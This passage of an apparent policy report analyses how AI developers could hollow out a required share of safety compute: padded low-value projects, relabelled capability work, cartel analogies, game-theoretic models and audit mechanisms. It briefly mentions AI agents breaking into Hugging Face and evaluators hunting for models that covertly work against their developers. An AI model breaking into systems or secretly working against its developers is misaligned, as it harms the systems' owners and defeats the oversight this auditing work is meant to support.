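| 1 | 61% | 39% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 59% | 41% |
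| 2 | 14% | 76% | 24% |

With $\sigma = 1.5$, an honest developer that drops the ten worst projects loses about 0.3 percent of the value, while one that drops the ten best loses 59 percent, even though both report 90 projects and the same amount of compute. With $\sigma = 0.5$, dropping the ten best loses only 22 percent, so project choice matters much less when the projects are closer in value.

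The 1.5 is an assumption, not an estimate, and the percentages are averages over many such lists. The example also adds up the projects' values as if they were independent, but a dull replication may be the reason people trust an important result.

A developer can drop the best projects only if it can tell which they are. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its advance estimates and the logarithm of the projects' true values. Dropping the tenth of projects with the highest estimates then costs

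$$\Phi(\rho\sigma - 1.28)$$

of the value. With $\sigma = 1.5$, that is 59 percent if the estimates are perfect, 30 percent if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 10 percent if they are worthless, the same as dropping ten projects at random. If nobody can predict which safety research will matter, a developer can't do much harm by choosing badly on purpose, but an honest developer can't do much good by choosing carefully either.

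### What AI companies have published

Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24 percent about interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal workings), 13 percent about robustness and 11 percent about safety evaluations. Only one paper was mainly about model organisms, and none was mainly about dangers from AI systems interacting with one another or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

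The largest category is also one of the most commercially useful, since training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful. Within it, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor methods that were nearly ready to use. Speculative methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, would take longer to pay off and might never do so. They also warned that companies might design evaluations that looked rigorous but were easy to pass. These were predictions based on incentives, which explain interpretability research less well. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may have more to do with its values and history than with profit.

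*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a later count that covers more companies and a wider range of topics. The researchers examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. About 4 percent of all the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with a set of high-risk subjects that included medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent at the universities. The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some.

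Both teams think commercial incentives shape what companies research, but they disagree about what is missing. Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on large-scale risks from accidents and misuse, and left out work on AI systems already in use. Strauss and colleagues think the focus on alignment is part of the problem and blame it partly on a preoccupation with existential risk. If a company moved compute from alignment research to studying the errors chatbots make in hospitals, its portfolio would look better by Strauss and colleagues' standard and probably worse by Delaney and colleagues'.

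Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect how famous a company is, but these figures would be hard to explain if the companies had mostly published low-value work.

Neither study could count unpublished work. Companies may keep robustness research secret because it would help attackers, hold back results that would help competitors, or not bother to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues' search also missed relevant research that Google DeepMind had published on cooperation between AI systems, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right words.

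Paper counts are also a poor guide to compute. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers in the later study, whereas Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in its sample week. The companies and years differ, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising because companies have more reason to withhold capability results than safety results. The papers also show only which safety research companies chose to publish when nobody required them to devote a share to safety, not what they would count toward a required share.

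### Finished studies that answer little

AI agents make it much cheaper to fill a share with studies that look complete. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works with tables has shifted. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

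They gave one paper 2 out of 6, a "reject," and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject." The agents managed the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault for them. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small tests on data they had often invented or picked by hand. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

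The agents mostly produced thorough, honest accounts of negative findings, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. A developer could fill a safety share with work like this, and the developer's records would show real experiments reported honestly. The researchers note that the agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up weak results. A safety floor creates similar pressure, since the developer has to use the compute whether or not anyone has a good idea.

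Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they say this could have affected the design. The researchers repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes. Newer models may do better, but the researchers couldn't test the stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

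The agents that worked on the ten alignment failures probably did better because they had a score to raise. A developer that relies on agents will therefore find measurable safety work easier than open-ended work, and its projects could shift toward measurable work without anyone intending it.

A developer can increase its number of safety projects while reducing their total value. For example, suppose it has 20 units of safety compute and runs 20 projects, each using one unit and worth 1. It then moves half of the compute to automated studies, each using a tenth of a unit and worth 0.02. With 10 of the original projects and 100 automated ones, its project count has risen from 20 to 110, but their total value has fallen from 20 to 12.

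Publication wouldn't necessarily reveal that the projects had little value. As Kirgis and colleagues note, a developer can submit many automatically written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each of 200 papers had a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the developer could expect ten to be accepted. Luck plays a large part in acceptance even when people write the papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

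### Bad choices made in good faith

A developer's projects are hard to judge mainly because experts disagree about which safety research is valuable. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven researchers and policy specialists graded nine AI companies, and none got better than a C− for its work on existential safety. The panel also criticized interpretability and reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention." Interpretability was the second-largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, so the criticism covers some of the companies' most prominent work.

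The companies reasonably answer that a developer has to detect a dangerous goal before it can decide not to release the model. That answer depends on the developer's willingness to hold the model back. But even if the panel was right, a company that put a quarter of its safety compute into interpretability could sincerely believe it was funding its best idea.

Researchers also change their minds about which safety work is worth doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was long a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as agency and intelligence rigorously. It moved away from the subject after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time. A developer that had funded this research earlier would have made an honest investment that looked poor in hindsight.

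A company can fill the share with low-value projects without acting in bad faith. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability results help a company recruit technical staff, so managers may fund interpretability partly because it is fashionable among the people they want to hire. A cautious manager with a quota of compute to use may also choose ten modest projects that will almost certainly work over one that will probably fail. If the long shots hold most of the value, the manager has unintentionally dropped the best projects.

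### What would point to intent

Hidden defection depends on what a developer knew, so the most telling evidence would date from when it chose the projects. It would be hard to explain away a message describing a project as useless but helpful for meeting the required share, or a decision to keep paying for a test after the staff running it had reported that no result could affect a release. Canceling projects just as they began to produce inconvenient findings would also look bad, although any single cancellation could have an ordinary cause.

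Repeated refusal of the safety staff's own priorities would be weaker evidence, but auditors who reviewed a sample of projects might find it more easily. Imagine that safety researchers rank 20 proposals of similar cost and managers fund ten. If the managers chose at random, the chance that they would fund none of the researchers' top five is

$$\binom{15}{10} \Big/ \binom{20}{10} \approx 1.6\%.$$

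A result like that, especially two years running, would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but it could still reflect honest disagreement if the managers thought the top five projects were unworkable. Staff might also exaggerate the merits of their favorite projects once they knew that someone would check the rankings.

Comparing how the same managers treat capability researchers would help. If they usually fund the capability team's first choices and usually refuse the safety team's, a general distrust of researchers' judgment can't explain the refusals. OpenAI reportedly refused requests from its Superalignment team in a similar way, but those refusals were about how much compute the team got, and they don't show that anyone deliberately chose useless projects for it.

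## How cartel members compete on what the agreement leaves open

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree not to compete on something, usually price. Cartels have long bound their members on one term and left them free on others. Fixing the price seldom ends the rivalry, because the members turn to non-price competition, such as offering better quality or service. They can spend much of the profit they had hoped to earn from the fixed price on this competition.

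### Why a fixed price leads to better service

*Price and Non-Price Competition* (Stigler, 1968) explains why cartel members compete on what the agreement leaves open. Suppose a cartel fixes the price at 100 and each unit costs 60 to make. Every extra sale then earns 40, so each seller wants to take customers from the others. It can't cut its price, but it can offer faster delivery or a longer warranty. As the sellers keep trying to outdo one another, their spending on service can rise toward 40 a unit, which would leave the cartel no profit.

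How far the spending rises depends on the buyers. Let $s$ be what a seller spends on service for each unit, so that it earns $40 - s$ per sale. Suppose that spending 1 more than its rivals do brings the seller a fraction $k$ more customers. It loses 1 on each sale it was already making and gains $k(40 - s)$ from new customers. It stops adding service when the two are equal, so

$$s^* = \max\left(0, \; 40 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

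| Extra customers for each extra unit of service spending | Service spending | Profit left per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% or less | 0 | 40 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 30 | 10 |
| 20% | 35 | 5 |

Every seller reasons the same way, so they match one another's service and none gains customers. Buyers get the extra service, though many might have preferred a lower price.

### Airlines that could not compete on fares

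Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares on American domestic flights. Airlines couldn't undercut their rivals, but they could still attract passengers by flying more often.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, a flight costs $6,000 however many people are on board, and the fare is $100. The flight breaks even with 60 passengers. With 80 passengers, each flight makes a $2,000 profit, so airlines have a reason to add flights until the average plane carries about 60. If the regulator then raised the fare to $120 to restore the airlines' profits, the break-even point would fall to 50 passengers, and the airlines could add flights until half their seats were empty.

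Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, estimated that airlines would have charged lower fares in 1969 without regulation. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, he blamed the higher actual fares on a lack of price competition and too much competition in service, mainly through frequent flights. A forecast for a sample of routes in the far western states predicted that airlines would cut flights by about 28 percent after deregulation. It also predicted that fares would rise on routes shorter than 100 miles, so regulation didn't make every flight too expensive. Both estimates compare real airlines with hypothetical ones. Passengers also value frequent flights, so not all of the extra spending was waste.

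*The CAB's Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation* (Douglas and Miller, 1974) describes the Civil Aeronautics Board's review of its fare policy, in which Douglas and Miller were expert witnesses for the Department of Transportation. They thought the analysis should apply to many other regulated industries where companies still compete.

Airlines flying the Atlantic set their fares jointly through the International Air Transport Association (IATA), subject to government approval. On 1 April 1958 they introduced a cheaper economy class. Time's *How the Great Sandwich War of 1958 Changed the Way We Eat* reports that IATA standardized the fares and seating, and limited the menu to coffee, tea, mineral water and a few simple, cold, inexpensive sandwiches.

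Uniform standards for economy class made it harder for airlines to compete. KLM's *The Origin of Economy Class* describes the Dutch airline's response as exploring the limits of what the rules allowed. Sandwiches varied widely between airlines. Pan American and TWA served egg salad or roast beef between two slices of bread, while SAS put five slices of ox tongue, a lettuce heart, asparagus and carrots on a single slice. Swissair offered twelve small appetizer sandwiches, a main sandwich and two dessert sandwiches.

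Time's *Not by Bread Alone* reported that April that Pan American had complained that putting roast chicken with salad, tomato and fried parsley on a piece of bread did not make it a sandwich. Sir William Hildred, the director general of IATA, largely agreed. According to Time's *So Much for the Sandwich*, he allowed open sandwiches only if they were cold, simple, unadorned and inexpensive, with a "substantial and visible" piece of bread. The ruling banned smoked salmon, caviar, asparagus and other luxuries, as well as helpings large enough to change the value of the meal. SAS also paid a $20,000 fine for a sales letter that had mocked its rivals' sandwiches, not for its own sandwiches.

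Parties to a safety floor could easily have the same kind of dispute. The airlines had agreed on a category without defining it, so IATA had to list ingredients. A list was enough because anyone could see whether a sandwich contained asparagus. A list of approved safety topics would be much easier to get around, since research on the same topic can be valuable or worthless.

### Sugar refiners and cement makers

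The Sugar Institute was a trade association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and the 1930s. Its code of ethics included rules of trade that made price cuts easier for other members to detect. Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute never fixed prices, output quotas or market shares.

Refiners needed rules on many terms because a refiner could give a discount without changing its listed price. Suppose a refiner announces a price of $5.00 for a bag of sugar and then gives a favored buyer free storage worth 20 cents. The buyer is effectively paying $4.80. To prevent such discounts, the Institute had to restrict terms such as storage and freight as well as the listed price.

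In a 2001 article based on notes of the Institute's meetings, the same two economists found that members still cheated, and that the others usually retaliated in a limited way without abandoning the arrangement. The meetings also gave members a chance to explain conduct that looked like cheating but wasn't.

Capacity is another term that cartels often leave open. *A Critique of Cartel Theory* (Ulen, 1979) argues that the standard theory ignores members' capacity and their rivalry in investment, and that including them changes its conclusions significantly. Norwegian cement producers, for example, shared their home market according to capacity, as Frode Steen and Lars Sørgard described in a 1999 article. Each producer could get a larger share by building more capacity, and the industry exported the cement that the home market didn't need.

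An invented example shows how such a rule works. Three producers share home sales of 900 tonnes, and each has the capacity to make 300. If one of them expands to 400, its share becomes

$$900 \times \frac{400}{400 + 300 + 300} = 360.$$

It sells 60 more tonnes at the protected price. If the other two also expand to 400, each of the three again sells 300 tonnes at home and has 100 tonnes of spare capacity.

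This case is closer to a padded safety share than the airline cases are, because the producers built up what counted under the agreement whether or not anyone needed it. But the producers had a reason to build as much as they could, while a developer under a safety floor has no reason to count more than the minimum.

### Why a safety floor pulls quality down

A price cartel and a safety floor both fix something that outsiders can observe, which shifts competition to things that are harder to observe. But they usually have opposite effects on quality. Airlines with fixed fares improved their service, whereas developers with a fixed safety share would have a reason to let the research get worse.

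The formula for service spending explains the difference. An airline spends on meals and extra flights because they win passengers, so $k$ is well above zero. Better research on deceptive models wins a developer few customers, because customers can't easily judge it, so $k$ is close to zero. The formula then gives no spending on quality, and any good safety research would have to come from the developer's other motives.

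Rent control is a closer match. Suppose tenants would pay $1,000 a month for a well-maintained apartment and $700 for the same apartment in poor repair, and that maintenance costs $150 a month. Without a cap, maintenance adds $300 to the rent, so the landlord pays for it and keeps $850. If the law caps the rent at $800, the landlord keeps $650 with maintenance and $700 without it, so the landlord lets the apartment decay. With a cap of $900, the landlord would still maintain the apartment, because doing so would leave $750 instead of $700.

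So a cap lowers quality only when it is strict enough, which in this example means below $850. The economist David Sims studied the end of rent control in Massachusetts in the 1990s and concluded that rent control had made rented homes worse, mostly through minor physical damage. The loss was real but modest, which is a reason not to assume that quality will collapse whenever a rule controls something else.

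Rent control caps the rent a landlord receives and a safety floor sets the minimum a developer must spend, but under both, the party that controls quality can save money by lowering it without losing business. Tenants can at least see a leaking ceiling and call a housing inspector, while a developer's weak safety research could go unnoticed by everyone outside the company until it had consequences.

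We found no documented case of a cartel whose members had to supply something to one another and knowingly supplied inferior goods, which would be the most direct precedent. Cartels probably offer few opportunities for this because they mostly require members to withhold something, such as output or discounts, which leaves no quality to lower. The prison company that met its staffing terms with warehouse guards is closer to a padded safety share, but it owed the guards to a government, not to its competitors.

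### How rivals would find out

A cartel member that improves its service has to tell buyers, so its rivals find out too. Airlines, for example, used meals to win passengers. SAS sent letters advertising against the American sandwiches, and the press was covering the dispute within three weeks of the first economy flights.

Secret price cuts are harder to catch than open ones, since a seller can offer one to a single large buyer. Stigler (1964) treated policing a cartel as a problem of information, because a member can earn more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Even a secret discount leaves some evidence, because the seller's rivals lose customers to it.

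Whether hidden defection would leave similar evidence depends on the method. A developer that relabels capability research should eventually have a better model, which rivals can see. But they would have trouble working out why it was better. Take a developer that openly uses 40 units of compute for capability research and relabels another 10 as safety work. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives. On that assumption, the developer's progress is

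$$\sqrt{50/40} \approx 1.12$$

times as fast as an honest developer's. Suppose the honest developer gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of general capability. After six months it has gained 7 points, and the one that relabels has gained about 7.8. A lead of 0.8 points is smaller than the two points between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which come from the same company. A rival could just as easily explain it by a better training method or a lucky experiment.

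Using weak agents or pointless projects would leave even less evidence, because neither is likely to produce a suspiciously good model.

A group of competitors also has limited power to investigate its own members. Genesove and Mullin point out that a company's divisions may hide poor results from head office too, but head office can control and audit its divisions' records more easily than a trade association can control and audit its members' records. The parties to a safety floor would have the same limited power as a trade association unless a government or a treaty gave someone stronger powers.

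### Whom the agreement protects

Cheating on a price cartel usually helps the public, because buyers pay less or get more for their money, as airline passengers did when they were served asparagus at the economy fare. But if a company cheated on a minimum safety standard, it would hurt the people the agreement is supposed to protect.

American courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, and the government prosecutes them, as it did in the Sugar Institute case that reached the Supreme Court in 1936. Most price cartels therefore have to police themselves. A government could put a safety floor into law and send inspectors, so developers may find it harder to get away with cheating than you would expect from the history of cartels. The Atlantic airlines are a partial exception because governments approved their fares and IATA could fine its members, but they still needed a special meeting to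 agree on what counted as a sandwich.

Members of a safety agreement also have different reasons to report a cheater than cartel members do. A cartel member that secretly discounts takes sales from the others, so they want it caught. A developer that does poor safety research puts its rivals in some danger, but most of the harm would fall on people outside the industry. Its rivals have a stronger reason to object if it uses the saved compute for capability research. But a rival that is padding its own safety share might not want to start an investigation that could extend to its own records.

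An agreement presented as protecting the public can also protect its members from competition. According to Time, IATA regulated the airlines because it feared that unrestrained competition would endanger the safety and quality of flights. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics of slowing AI development worry that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A safety floor might do this if large developers could meet it with work they had already planned while a small developer had to give up compute it needed. Competition would then weaken, and the public would gain little additional safety.

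### Whether cheating ends the agreement

If the other parties discover hidden defection, they might abandon the agreement or complain and carry on. The agreement can also stay in force after the safety work it requires has stopped, if they never discover the defection.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. It represents the state of alignment research or institutions' preparedness. If either firm goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The firms are racing if both advance at full speed and pacing if both stay level with the threshold.

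In one version, a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, which happens after a fixed lag $L$. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the other can react. In the intermediate range of risk, the threat that the other firm will race forever once it sees the deviation supports pacing. The cheater would keep its lead but also face the danger of the race that follows.

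The condition is easy to calculate if the disaster rate has a constant value $\lambda$ whenever a firm is above the threshold. Let $r$ be the discount rate, $\alpha$ the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ the rate at which the rival's full-speed progress lowers it. Relative to a firm's starting profit, pacing forever is worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)},$$

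and secretly racing is worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1 - e^{-aL}}{a} + \frac{e^{-aL}}{b},$$

where $a = r - \alpha + \beta g + \lambda$ and $b = r - \alpha + \beta + \lambda$. The first term of $B(L)$ covers the period before the rival finds out and the second covers the race afterward. Since $a$ is smaller than $b$, a longer lag makes cheating worth more. Pacing can last only if $B(L)$ is no greater than $P$.

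The table uses a discount rate of 30 percent a year, with $\alpha$ at 20 percent a year, $\beta$ at 10 percent a year and $g$ at one half. These values have the same proportions as in one of the paper's examples, with years chosen as the unit of time. They are not estimates for real companies.

| Disaster rate per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
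| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

When the risk is 10 percent or more, a firm wouldn't want to race ahead even if nobody could ever find out, because racing would put its own profits at too much risk. Between 5 and 10 percent, cooperation depends on how soon each firm can see what the other is doing. In this version of the model, both firms racing is still an equilibrium however long that delay is, so a high risk makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

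Relabeled capability research fits this model fairly well, because it amounts to secret speed. Poor safety research doesn't fit directly, because safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, it would mainly lower $g$. Suppose both firms neglected their safety work so badly that the threshold rose at a quarter of full speed instead of half. The lowest disaster rate at which pacing is possible is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so it would rise from 5 to 7.5 percent. At a disaster rate of 6 percent, the firms could no longer pace, even with no lag, because keeping level with the slower threshold would mean giving up too much growth.

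The model also assumes that every deviation is discovered after the lag. Deployment does reveal a stronger AI model, but no similar event reveals that a safety team spent the year working on an older one. If a deviation is never discovered, cooperation holds only in the case shown in the last row of the table.

Actual cartels have often been more forgiving than the firms in this model. After the sandwich ruling, the Atlantic airlines kept their agreement, and according to Time, economy menus didn't change much until deregulation in the 1970s. The sugar refiners tolerated some cheating. John Murray Forbes, a nineteenth-century railroad president whom Ulen quotes, said of his own industry, "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition." However, the law journal article *Nonprice Competition* proposes that competition on terms other than price is a widespread and powerful barrier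 to collusion. These examples can be consistent with that claim, because cartels that failed early, or never formed because the would-be members expected such competition, leave fewer records than those that survived.

AI developers might tolerate cheating for a similar reason. Suppose two developers have a safety floor and each can do its safety work well or badly. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both do it well and 2 if both do it badly. If only one does it well, that one gets 1 and the other gets 3.5. An open breakdown of the agreement would give each of them 1.5, because it would bring bad publicity and perhaps stricter laws.

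A developer that believes its rival will do good work with probability $p$ expects a payoff of $4p + (1-p)$ from doing good work and $3.5p + 2(1-p)$ from doing bad work. Good work is better only if $p$ is above two-thirds, so if a few rumors lower the developer's confidence from 80 to 60 percent, it switches to bad work. Its rival may then switch too, leaving each with a payoff of 2. Neither wants to withdraw, since withdrawing would give it only 1.5, and both go on reporting the agreed share.

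These payoffs are invented, and a developer that cared more about safety would keep doing good work at lower levels of trust. But the payoffs show how an agreement could stop producing good safety work without anyone leaving it. That could be worse for the public than a breakdown, because a government that sees every developer reporting 25 percent may conclude that it doesn't need to act.

An honest developer in such an agreement would also have trouble proving its honesty. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that decide when to stop developing and can't start again. If each firm sees only after a delay that the other has stopped, development goes further and the risk of disaster rises. A developer that does good safety research has a similar problem when its rivals can see only the percentage. They might respond to its restraint if they could observe it, although in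 Gan's model, rivals that respond to a single lab's restraint slow down only partway.

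## Checks and rules that would make low-quality compliance harder

An honest developer could let outside auditors examine the safety work behind the percentage it reports, which would show its rivals more than the percentage alone. The auditors would need different evidence to detect each method of hidden defection, and some of it is much easier to get than the rest.

### What auditors could look at

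*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Some of them would also suit auditors of a safety floor, who would look for missing or poor safety work rather than banned research. The table matches six kinds of evidence to the methods of hidden defection they could expose. Scher wrote about bans, so these matches are inferences from how each method works.

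| Evidence | What it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | A missing share, or a convenient base or period | Says nothing about the quality of the work |
| Model versions | Weaker agents for safety than for capability | Only the company can list its unreleased models |
| Research plans registered in advance | Late relabeling, and projects with no clear purpose | A vague plan fits almost any result |
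| Code and experiment records | Relabeled capability work | The same code can serve both purposes |
| Staff interviews | Any method, including what managers knew | Staff may be afraid to talk, or may not know |
| Unexplained capability gains | Relabeled capability work | Gains have many other causes |

Compute logs are the best understood of these checks. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and measure compute, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. Two experiments might run the same training program on different data, one to make a model more honest and the other to make it better at chemistry, and their chips would draw about the same power.

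Registering plans in advance would make it harder to relabel a project near the end of a quarter. Before using any compute, a team could write down its question, which result would change a decision, and which model its agents would run on. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. A developer whose work differs from its registered plan also can't easily blame a misunderstanding. But researchers often change direction for good reasons, and nobody can reliably predict what a project will lead to.

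Companies will resist showing their code to outsiders. An AI system could instead read the code and report only the findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training method in a project that the company had described as safety testing. Auditors would still have to confirm that the system had seen all the code and that nobody could trick it with misleading comments.

Interviews are probably the best check on low-value projects, because researchers often know a project is pointless long before outsiders do. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. With rewards, people might come forward even if auditors never thought to interview them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A cheaper measure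 is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement of compliance. Scher thinks a highly competent cheater would get around this, but the head of a safety team might refuse to state falsely that the team had received the models it asked for.

Capability gains are a weak signal of relabeling. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for rivals, relabeling ten units of compute would put a developer less than a point ahead on Epoch AI's index after six months. Scher treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate, partly because researchers can't predict well how much a given input will improve a model. He also cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A relabeled project could therefore be valuable and barely show up in the logs. However, many ideas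 that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more compute.

### The access companies have granted

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October 2026, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Other evaluators work under less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

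Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publication. METR is therefore probably better placed than any other outsider to check the 6 percent safety share that Anthropic reported for its sample week. But METR's stated task is to assess risk, which gives it no particular reason to add up chip-hours by project.

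A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. None of these tasks includes checking how OpenAI divides its compute.

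The terms would also limit an audit of a safety share. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. An auditor would most want to meet a researcher whose best proposals the company keeps refusing, and OpenAI could leave that researcher off the list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the program falls far short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the promise was broken but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, which seems fair for a program that no law required.

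Even with good access, auditors may have too much to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." An audit of a year's safety research at a large company would cover far more than one incident.

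### What the White House accord requires

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to hire outside auditors, which none of them had to do before. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator check this too, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

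The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and sets no technical standards for the audits. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

An auditor under the accord judges whether a company's controls work, but doesn't assess its research. A company with excellent monitoring could therefore pass even if nobody learned anything from its research. A later agreement could have the same auditor review compute logs and project lists. The auditor would already have a desk, a security clearance and a reporting line to the board, so this wouldn't require a new negotiation over access.

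As of early December, the companies were still putting the accord into practice. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A government report on AI's risks and opportunities should follow at about that time, because the federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to write it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

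### Why a small sample proves little

Auditors who can't read everything have to sample, and they will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose they wrongly flag 10 percent of honest projects and catch only half of the mislabeled ones. If a developer has mislabeled 30 percent of its counted projects, the chance that they flag a randomly chosen project is

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22.$$

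In a sample of 10 projects from a cheating developer, they flag at least one with probability $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or 92 percent. For an honest developer, the probability is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. A rule that treated any flag as a violation would catch most cheats, but it would also wrongly find about two-thirds of honest developers in violation.

A larger sample makes it much easier to tell the two developers apart. Among 100 projects, the auditors should expect about 22 flags at the cheating developer and 10 at the honest one. If they opened an investigation at 16 or more flags, they would investigate the cheating developer about 95 percent of the time and the honest one about 4 percent of the time. However, a developer that mislabeled only 10 percent of its projects would average 14 flags and escape investigation about two times in three.

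These figures assume the auditors know their own error rate, which they probably wouldn't. At a company whose safety research overlaps with capability research, they might wrongly flag 20 percent of honest projects instead of 10. That company would get about 20 flags in 100 projects even if it had mislabeled nothing, almost as many as the cheating developer. The auditors could estimate their error rate by mixing in projects whose correct label everyone already agreed on. But their mistakes may share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of one research method, and then auditing 100 projects would give them less evidence than 100 independent checks.

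Projects also differ in size. If one relabeled project uses 30 percent of the counted compute and 99 small ones use the rest, a random sample of 10 projects will include the large one only 10 percent of the time. If auditors instead picked 10 chip-hours at random and examined the projects that used them, they would examine the large one 97 percent of the time, though they might still fail to recognize it as capability work.

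Fining developers for every flag would make false alarms expensive. Suppose auditors check one counted project in ten with the original error rates, and the developer's recovery rate is 0.5. A mislabeled unit of compute then draws a fine 5 percent of the time, and an honest unit 1 percent of the time. In the small model of the developer's incentives, the developer fills a 25-unit floor with real safety research only if the fine is at least 7.5 times the value of the compute. At that level, an honest developer would expect to pay fines worth almost two units of capability compute for work it had labeled correctly. It seems better to follow up each flag with interviews and a second set of reviewers, and to fine the developer only for mislabeling that the auditors can then prove.

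### Publishing the counted research

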